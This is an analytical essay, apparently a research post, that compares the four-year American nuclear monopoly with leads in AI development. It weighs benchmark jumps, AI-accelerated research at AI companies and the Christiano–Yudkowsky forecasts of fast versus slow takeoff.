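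Another commenter drew a different lesson from the missing theory. The builders of nuclear weapons had the mathematics first, so they knew roughly what they would get. By contrast, Thomas Savery built his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such a machine could be, and the early engines were very poor. The commenter exaggerated in calling the first bombs nearly optimal, since Little Boy split only 1.4% of its uranium. But the comparison still gives a separate reason to expect AI to improve by stages. AI developers mostly build a system first and find out afterwards what it can do, and engineers who work that way usually start with something weak, though the ceramic superconductors were an exception.

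## What a four-year lead gave the United States

For a little over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimated that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, enough for one country to impose its will on all its rivals. His best guess was that two years would not have been enough. He thought a country would need a much longer lead in any other technology, and he asked readers who knew the history better to correct him.

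### How many bombs there were

The official count of American bombs comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994):

| End of June | Years since the first test | Bombs | Combined yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 1 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 2 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 3 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 4 | 170 | 4,190 |
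| 1950 | 5 | 299 | 9,530 |
| 1951 | 6 | 438 | 35,250 |
| 1953 | 8 | 1,169 | 72,800 |

Some reference works give higher numbers, such as Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which lists 32 bombs for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Each figure is the average of two successive official counts, rounded up where necessary, so they probably estimate the stockpile at the end of each year. The country had barely a dozen bombs until the middle of 1947, and one reader of Christiano's post was wrong to say this was still true in 1948.

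The table supports Christiano's distinction between a two-year lead and a four-year lead. The United States would have had 13 bombs at the end of a two-year lead and 170 at the end of a four-year lead. Even 170 was small compared with the stockpile's peak of 31,255 in 1967, a figure from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

By the Strategic Bombing Survey's estimates, a ton of ordinary bombs did as much harm as 7 to 17 tons of atomic yield. At those ratios, the whole stockpile of June 1949 was equivalent to between 250,000 and 600,000 tons of ordinary bombs. The Allies dropped about 1.36 million tons on Germany during the war, and German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. An atomic attack would have done its damage within weeks, leaving the enemy far less time for repairs, but it might not have ended a war with a country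 as large as the Soviet Union.

### How many bombs the Air Force could drop

For most of the monopoly, the United States could not have used even these bombs quickly. It stored them as parts, and in exercises in early 1948 a team of 39 people took two days to assemble one. That spring, the only trained team was in the Pacific preparing for tests. Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for dropping the bombs, had six trained atomic crews in January 1948. Jacob Battle, in a West Point publication, counts only 22 aircraft able to carry the bomb in 1947 and says the command had no access to the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission guarded closely.

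Its other bombers were in poor condition too. In May 1947, the command tried to fly every B-29 it could in a mock attack on New York. It got 101 into the air, but another 30 stayed on the ground for lack of maintenance and supplies (Hopkins, *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1976*, 1976). The much larger B-36 began to arrive in June 1948 but was not fully operational until 1951.

That same month the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb and the United States had fifty. The Air Force sent B-29s to Germany and Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The first unit with bombers that could carry one arrived in July 1949, after the blockade had ended. Fear of the bomb did not prevent the blockade, but it may have kept Soviet fighters from attacking the aircraft that supplied the city.

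### What the war planners expected

In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The war plan at the time called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 urban areas within about thirty days. If the stockpile grew steadily between official counts, the United States did not have 133 bombs until about March 1949, so it could have carried out the full plan only during the last six months of its monopoly.

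Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that every bomb would reach its target. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure 4 million more and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, with worse damage to the oil industry. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda for most Soviet citizens and increase their will to fight. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later as fuel and equipment ran short.

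The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had commissioned the assessment, accepted most of it but described its psychological conclusions as informed opinion. The Soviet record supports those conclusions, since the country kept fighting Germany while it lost around 27 million people and much of its industrial territory. Even so, Harmon and colleagues wanted the bomb used early in any war, because nothing else could seriously damage Soviet war production so quickly. They regarded the bomb as a major part of a long war effort, which falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

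### Whether the bombers would have got through

Several of Christiano's readers doubted that the bombs would have reached their targets, because the B-29 was slow and new jet fighters were making it obsolete. The Korean War provides some evidence for this. In October 1951, Soviet-flown MiG-15 jets shot down three of eight B-29s on one daylight raid, and the Air Force then switched to bombing at night. But the Soviet Union had few jets of that kind before 1949, so the B-29 was less vulnerable during most of the monopoly.

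An atomic force can also tolerate losses that would ruin a conventional one. If a bomber force loses 5% of its aircraft on every mission, after 25 missions only

0.95^25 ≈ 28%

of the original aircraft are left. An atomic bomber might have to reach its target only once. At the end of 1948 Strategic Air Command had 486 B-29s, several times as many as it had bombs, so ordinary bombers could have flown alongside the atomic ones to confuse the defences. Fighters would probably have made an attack costlier and less complete without stopping it.

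Being first to invent a weapon doesn't give a country a large supply of it. Germany was years ahead in ballistic missiles, fired about 3,000 V-2s and still lost. The United States had the same problem with the bomb in 1945, since the first test gave it a working design and hardly any bombs. Another reader thought the bomb was nothing special as a lead, because four years of progress in fighters, tanks or codebreaking, given to one side, would also have decided the Second World War. This may be true of a whole air force or army equipped four years ahead of its enemy, but that is a larger advantage than being first to invent a weapon.

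### A lead the United States did not press

The best answer to these objections is that the stockpile was small partly by choice. One defender of Christiano's estimate argued that the right comparison is with a United States that kept up wartime production and intended to use its bombs. It would have needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to destroy it, and the defender thought a dozen well-maintained bombs on Moscow and the main centres of war production might have been enough.

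The figure of a dozen is hard to believe after the officers' assessment of 1949, but the argument about production is strong. On 30 July 1945 General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Army's chief of staff to expect three or four bombs in September, rising to seven in December and more after that. If the plants had made 18 bombs by the end of 1945 and then only seven a month, by the end of June 1947 the country would have had

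18 + (7 × 18) = 144 bombs,

eleven times as many as it really had. In September 1945 Army Air Forces planners had put the minimum requirement at 123. A two-year lead might therefore have produced the arsenal that actually took nearly four years. Groves's forecast may have been too hopeful, since engineers had to shut down one of the three plutonium reactors in March 1946 when its graphite swelled. Still, the slow growth after the war owed a great deal to demobilisation and small budgets.

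Some well-informed people thought the United States should attack while it was ahead. The best known is John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb and became a consultant to RAND in 1948. He believed war was certain once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal. In a remark usually dated to 1950, he said if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would rather do it today. His view is evidence that an expert thought the lead was worth using, but it is weaker evidence that the lead was decisive, because someone who thinks a war is inevitable will prefer to fight it early even if he expects it to be long and terrible.

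The philosopher Bertrand Russell is also reputed to have wanted a preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he wanted to threaten war conditionally, in the hope of preventing one. Using a monopoly to threaten takes fewer resources than using it to attack, but a threat works only if the other side believes it. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had told his contacts how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, so Soviet leaders could estimate how few bombs the United States had to back any threat.

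The American advantage also outlasted the first Soviet test. According to TIME's *Background For War* (1950), the main argument for preventive war was that effective American superiority would never again be so great, since most military men thought the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred bombs. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about five bombs in 1950 and two hundred only around 1955. The United States was therefore better able to carry out an atomic attack in the early 1950s than at any time during its monopoly, though by then it risked retaliation, at least against its allies.

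One of Christiano's readers guessed that the United States held back because killing millions of people without being attacked was politically unacceptable. If so, a lead that is nearly useless to a government with scruples can be decisive for a ruthless one. Even after a successful attack or ultimatum, the United States would have had to stop every other country from building a bomb, and Christiano's readers disagreed about whether it could. A country with a monopoly could demand inspections anywhere, but its inspectors would have to know where to look. According to one reader, Israel had already built a bomb by 1968, when the CIA thought it might begin a weapons programme within several years.

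### Nobody knew how long the lead would last

The United States could not plan around a four-year lead because it did not know how long its lead would last. Groves at first expected the monopoly to last twenty years, and most American estimates gradually settled on a Soviet bomb in 1952 or 1953. A few analysts suggested 1949, which was correct.

Spying explains part of the surprise. It saved the Soviet Union an estimated two to five years or so. Without it, the first Soviet test might have come between 1951, when the United States had 438 bombs, and 1954, when it had 1,703. Because the stockpile was growing so fast, those extra years would have been worth far more than the first four.

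Another of Christiano's readers argued that the stolen designs mattered less than knowing which superweapon would work. Governments had paid for many kinds during the war, including bats carrying firebombs. By destroying Hiroshima, the United States revealed that the atomic bomb worked, and Stalin expanded his programme at once. Any use of a new weapon, or even a public test, shortens its owner's lead in this way.

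### Making bombs and copying software

One reader thought the slow growth of the stockpile made the bomb a poor analogy for AI. The United States needed years after its first success to produce bombs in quantity, but anyone who has written a program can copy it at almost no cost. Another reader objected that an AI must still move physical things to do serious harm, and a third answered that it could do plenty of harm through computers alone.

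Copying a model is nearly free, but running the copies takes chips and electricity. We can estimate how many copies a developer could run at once. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Running it takes about two per parameter for every token it writes. In the time a cluster of computers needs to train a model, the same cluster could therefore write about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Suppose training uses 15 trillion tokens and lasts 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds. The cluster could then write

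(3 × 15 trillion) / 8.6 million ≈ 5.2 million tokens a second.

Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so suppose they reach only a tenth of their training rate. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, the developer could run about 10,000 copies on the day training ended. By comparison, the United States had nine bombs a year after its first test.

Going far beyond 10,000 copies is an industrial problem again. A million copies would need a hundred such clusters. If each cluster had 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, the total would be about 2.2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. A developer without access to that many chips has to wait for factories and power supplies, much as the Air Force waited for plutonium.

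The chips may already be running older models, though. A company can replace those models with a better one in days, while the United States had to rebuild its arsenal bomb by bomb. From 1950 to 1952 it retired 521 weapons, according to a Department of Energy count that includes weapons withdrawn for conversion or modification. Going from one working example to many is therefore likely to take much less time for AI than it did for the bomb, as long as there are enough existing computers to run the copies. In this respect, a lead of months in AI could be as useful as a lead of years was in 1945.

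A lead in AI could also be much easier to lose. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, but its engineers still had to make the plutonium. Their first production reactor started up in June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet test. A spy who copied a finished AI model would have stolen the product itself, and his government could run it immediately on whatever chips it had. Any lead the original developer still had would come from having more chips.

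## Whether recent AI progress shows jumps of either kind

Explosions of every kind can be compared in joules, but AI ability has no such unit. Researchers instead use test scores, the length of the tasks a model can finish, or an index that combines many tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these scales has equal steps like a thermometer's, so nobody can read the size of a jump off a graph. This is a fair warning about small jumps, but a very large one should still show up on most reasonable scales, as the bomb does whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. Cost is easier to measure, though the price of an AI model's work can fall a hundredfold in a year.

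### A high score at a high price

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Most people find them fairly easy, but OpenAI's language models took four years to get from 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, in 2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computing power. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, calls this a "step-function increase".

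On a straight line from 2020 to 2024, the models gained 1.25 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, the step to 75.7% comes to

(75.7 − 5) / 1.25 ≈ 57 years

of earlier progress, which would make it a substantial discontinuity. But a line through two points is a poor trend, and this one leaves out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had already scored about 30%. It also leaves out programs written specially for the puzzles. Simple trial and error could solve up to half of them, and a large combination of cheap competition entries scored 81% on a separate hidden set. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. The leap was very large for a general language model and much smaller for AI as a whole.

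The cost is uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. It generated about 335,000 tokens per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 57 million in the more expensive one. At $80 per million tokens, the price of the later model o3-pro, that is about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. An earlier ARC Prize table lists $200 instead of $26 because it used the price of a more expensive model. People solved the puzzles for about $5 each, so o3 was at least five times as expensive as a person, and about 900 times as expensive in the higher setting, where it performed best.

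The price then fell quickly. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 60.8% for 50 cents a puzzle. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64, so a slightly better result than o3's best cost

4,560 / 11.64 ≈ 390

times less after one year. The atomic bomb also became cheap for its power only after it had become powerful, though it took several years. Unlike the bomb's builders, OpenAI could choose how much to spend on each attempt, and it was already selling weaker reasoning models.

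Testing conditions can greatly affect scores on a newer test in the same series. ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and the best models at first scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a total cost of $26,000, when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When the testing software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. At the "low" reasoning setting, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

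ARC Prize again calls the result a step-function change. Yudkowsky could cite it as a case where one missing piece made most of the difference. It is also a reason to be cautious about any single leap in a score, because the model was the same in both sets of tests.

### Whether any step breaks the trend

A series with many points is better evidence than two scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best known. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines its measure, the time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of those researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model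 may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person that long.

Growth in AI time horizons has sped up. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised figures, estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also shortened its estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

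It is harder to find a single model that broke it. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, had one of 11 hours 59 minutes. This is a 1.8-fold increase. If horizons double every four months, it represents

4 × log₂(1.8) ≈ 3.4 months

of progress, so Opus 4.6 arrived about six weeks early. On the old seven-month trend, it was about four months early. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the horizon rose only from 55 to 70 minutes, which is slightly behind the faster trend.

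AI Impacts' measure could hardly have given any other result. A 13% gain in explosives would have counted as a century of progress, but time horizons grow so fast that ten years of progress at one doubling every seven months would be a factor of

2^(120/7) ≈ 145,000.

To make a ten-year jump in this series, a model would have to go from twelve-hour tasks to tasks that take a person more than eight hundred working years. Going from twelve hours to a full working month would be only about 15 months of progress at the faster rate, yet it could completely change what companies trust AI to do. The lack of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence against the kind of sudden change Yudkowsky expects.

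The measurements also get worse as models improve, because METR needs longer tasks and has to time people doing them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

AI has probably had at least one ten-year jump. In 2021 Christiano examined the ratings of Go programs, which had been rising by about 200 points a year. He put DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings that exaggerate differences at the top, he guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule. Language models now attract far more money and people than Go programs did, and their progress so far has been smoother.

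Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. METR used Anthropic's version of the index to study how fast the company's models are improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says Anthropic's scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold increase in the rate of improvement. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4.

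At the old rate, 29 points would have taken nearly two years, so in one year Anthropic moved about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. Several successive models contributed. The most discussed step was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It seems to have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and the company priced it at five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If its size explains the step, the improvement came partly from spending more, and later models may return towards a slower pace.

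The largest recent step is on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, and measured how often people judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

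The rate therefore nearly doubled from one model to the next, and with 240 projects chance can't explain a difference of twenty points. How far ahead of trend this was depends on the scale, as Lewis would expect. The climb from 2.5% to 21% took about a year. If points are the right unit, the next step was worth

(41.3 − 21) / (21 − 2.5) ≈ 1.1 years.

But a gain of the same number of points means different things near zero and near the middle of a scale, so statisticians often compare odds instead. The odds of success rose about tenfold in the first year and then 2.6-fold with Fable 5.2, so the step equals about five months of progress at the first year's rate. Neither this estimate nor the one based on points is close to ten years. However, the success rate rose from one in forty to two in five in only thirteen months, which makes an enormous difference to a company deciding whether to hire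 a freelancer.

### The mathematical problems of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science within weeks of each other. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November, as did a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in topology.

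Steady improvement can produce a sudden run of results if the remaining problems are close together in difficulty. This result looks like a jump from outside because no AI had solved a problem this famous a year earlier, but a list of famous open problems includes only those that mathematicians haven't been able to solve. Suppose mathematicians had solved every problem up to difficulty 100, the famous open ones lay between 100 and 110, and AI started at zero and gained 10 points a year. AI would solve no famous problem for ten years and all of them in the eleventh.

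Different groups reached similar results at nearly the same time, which makes a general rise in ability a more likely explanation than one group's lucky insight. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) dates its model's discovery of the main algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. A start-up, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model.

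How hard a problem is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, says the paper on that problem is only five pages long. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that researchers found simpler proofs of the refutation within days. Most of them had believed the hypothesis and built on it, so relatively few were trying to refute it. Some of these problems may have stayed open because people looked in the wrong place. An AI that can try many approaches can solve such problems without being much better at mathematics than people are.

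A jump in ability is still a possible explanation. Five such results in six weeks is extremely fast even if the problems were similarly difficult, and most of the models were internal, so outsiders could not track their improvement. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the success rates of successive internal models on the same set of unsolved problems.

Little is known about what the results cost. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof on the third day of a run. If it had used a thousand AI chips at $3 an hour, three full days would have cost

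1,000 × 72 × $3 = $216,000,

about the price of one or two mathematicians for a year. The number of chips is invented, and the sum is a marginal cost, like the $25 million price of Fat Man. An average cost would also include the training of the model and every run that failed, and companies seldom publish those.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI research has a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, signs of it should appear first inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how its own researchers use AI agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks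 that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but these sums are still comparable to a researcher's pay. For now, the company is getting more research done, but it isn't clear that the research is cheaper.

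Besides writing code, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and people have often expected this to remain a human strength. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts.

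That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If it grew steadily, the best model was about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December and matched them around June. From then on, a company had reason to prefer the AI's choice of experiments on tasks of this kind, even if the trend did not change in June. The eight tasks were small enough to test in this way, so the result may not carry over to year-long research programmes.

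The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

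Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise have been. This follows if 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9-fold estimate comes from AI:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

We can convert this roughly into the terms of the nuclear pile. With human researchers as the outside source that the pile multiplies by 1/(1 − k), a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress corresponds to a multiplication factor of

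k = 1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41.

METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 would put k between about 0.2 and 0.6. On this reading, AI research is well below the point where it could keep accelerating without people, which is a k of 1. Lifland and colleagues also considered a figure of 1.2 for May 2026, which gives a k of 0.17. If k kept rising by the same amount every six months, it would pass 1 around the start of 2028.

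This sketch has weaknesses. It relies on two uncertain numbers, and a neutron count settles within moments of a change in the pile, while an improvement in AI may take months to affect the next model. But the sketch shows why a doubled pace can be more alarming than it sounds. The pace doubles as k rises from 0 to 0.5, and an equal further rise, to 1, makes it grow without limit.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations predict that the AI researcher will arrive between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they keep only the versions of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date is February 2027.

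The speed-up surprised them. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. This suggests that AI's contribution to research can rise faster than a careful gradual model predicts. But METR's study was by far their most important evidence, so their forecast largely follows from METR's estimate and adds little independent support to it.

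Other measures were less dramatic. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in 2025, AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. METR's estimate of the research speed-up, however, puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the first covers a wide range of predictions from 2025 and early 2026, while the second describes one leading company in the autumn.

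Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D. After eleven weeks inside the company, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but bottlenecks often become visible only when everything around them has sped up. If AI made coding and the choice of experiments almost instant, researchers would still have to wait for the experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

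### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few disagreements that would be settled before AI transformed the world. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own probability at under 8% and Yudkowsky's at over 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold later resolved as yes, with Christiano's agreement.

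Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should double the odds in favour of his forecasting against Christiano's, if nothing else distinguishes them. Had no AI won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models. He would change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem, which he had given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving. His prediction about the hardest problem held. In 2025 neither model solved the sixth problem. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a very hard algebra problem, but under the rule Christiano had set beforehand, the hardest problem that year was a combinatorics problem,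 which AlphaProof failed to solve.

The medal came sooner than Christiano expected but not abruptly, since Google's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using a coach's difficulty ratings, which run up to 50. The models solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. A Google model had already solved an American olympiad problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The main advance was reliability, since each model submitted one answer per problem and made no errors in the five it solved. The forecasts were therefore a much better test of when AI would reach a certain level than of whether it would get there suddenly. Christiano had said beforehand that the result would reveal little about progress in crowded fields.

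### World output and the stage before takeoff

Most of the record so far fits both views. Yudkowsky allows for smooth trends before a threshold, and Christiano allows for very rapid progress. Both can therefore accept rapidly growing time horizons, an early gold medal, and a burst of mathematical results once AI reached the necessary level. Falling prices also fit both views.

The speed-up of research is more informative. METR's estimate for Anthropic matches the stage of doubled progress that Christiano predicted and Yudkowsky thought might be very short. The acceleration has been visible for about a year, though AI probably accounted for a smaller share of it at first. This is modest evidence for Christiano's view, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 suggest that the stage could end before it has affected most of the economy.

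AI has had little effect on the economy so far. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, and output is still growing by only about 3% a year. Even in the United States, where companies are spending heavily on AI, output would take more than sixteen years to double at the annual rate reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI debatable.

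Neither man expected the economy to be doubling quickly by 2026, so this doesn't refute either of them. But the test becomes harder to pass if powerful AI is close. Suppose world output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. For it to double over the four years to the end of 2028, it would have to grow in each of the last two by

√(2 / 1.03²) − 1 ≈ 37%.

No large economy has ever grown that fast. So if AI became able before the end of 2028 to double world output in a single year, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's own definition, even if every measure of AI ability had risen smoothly until then.
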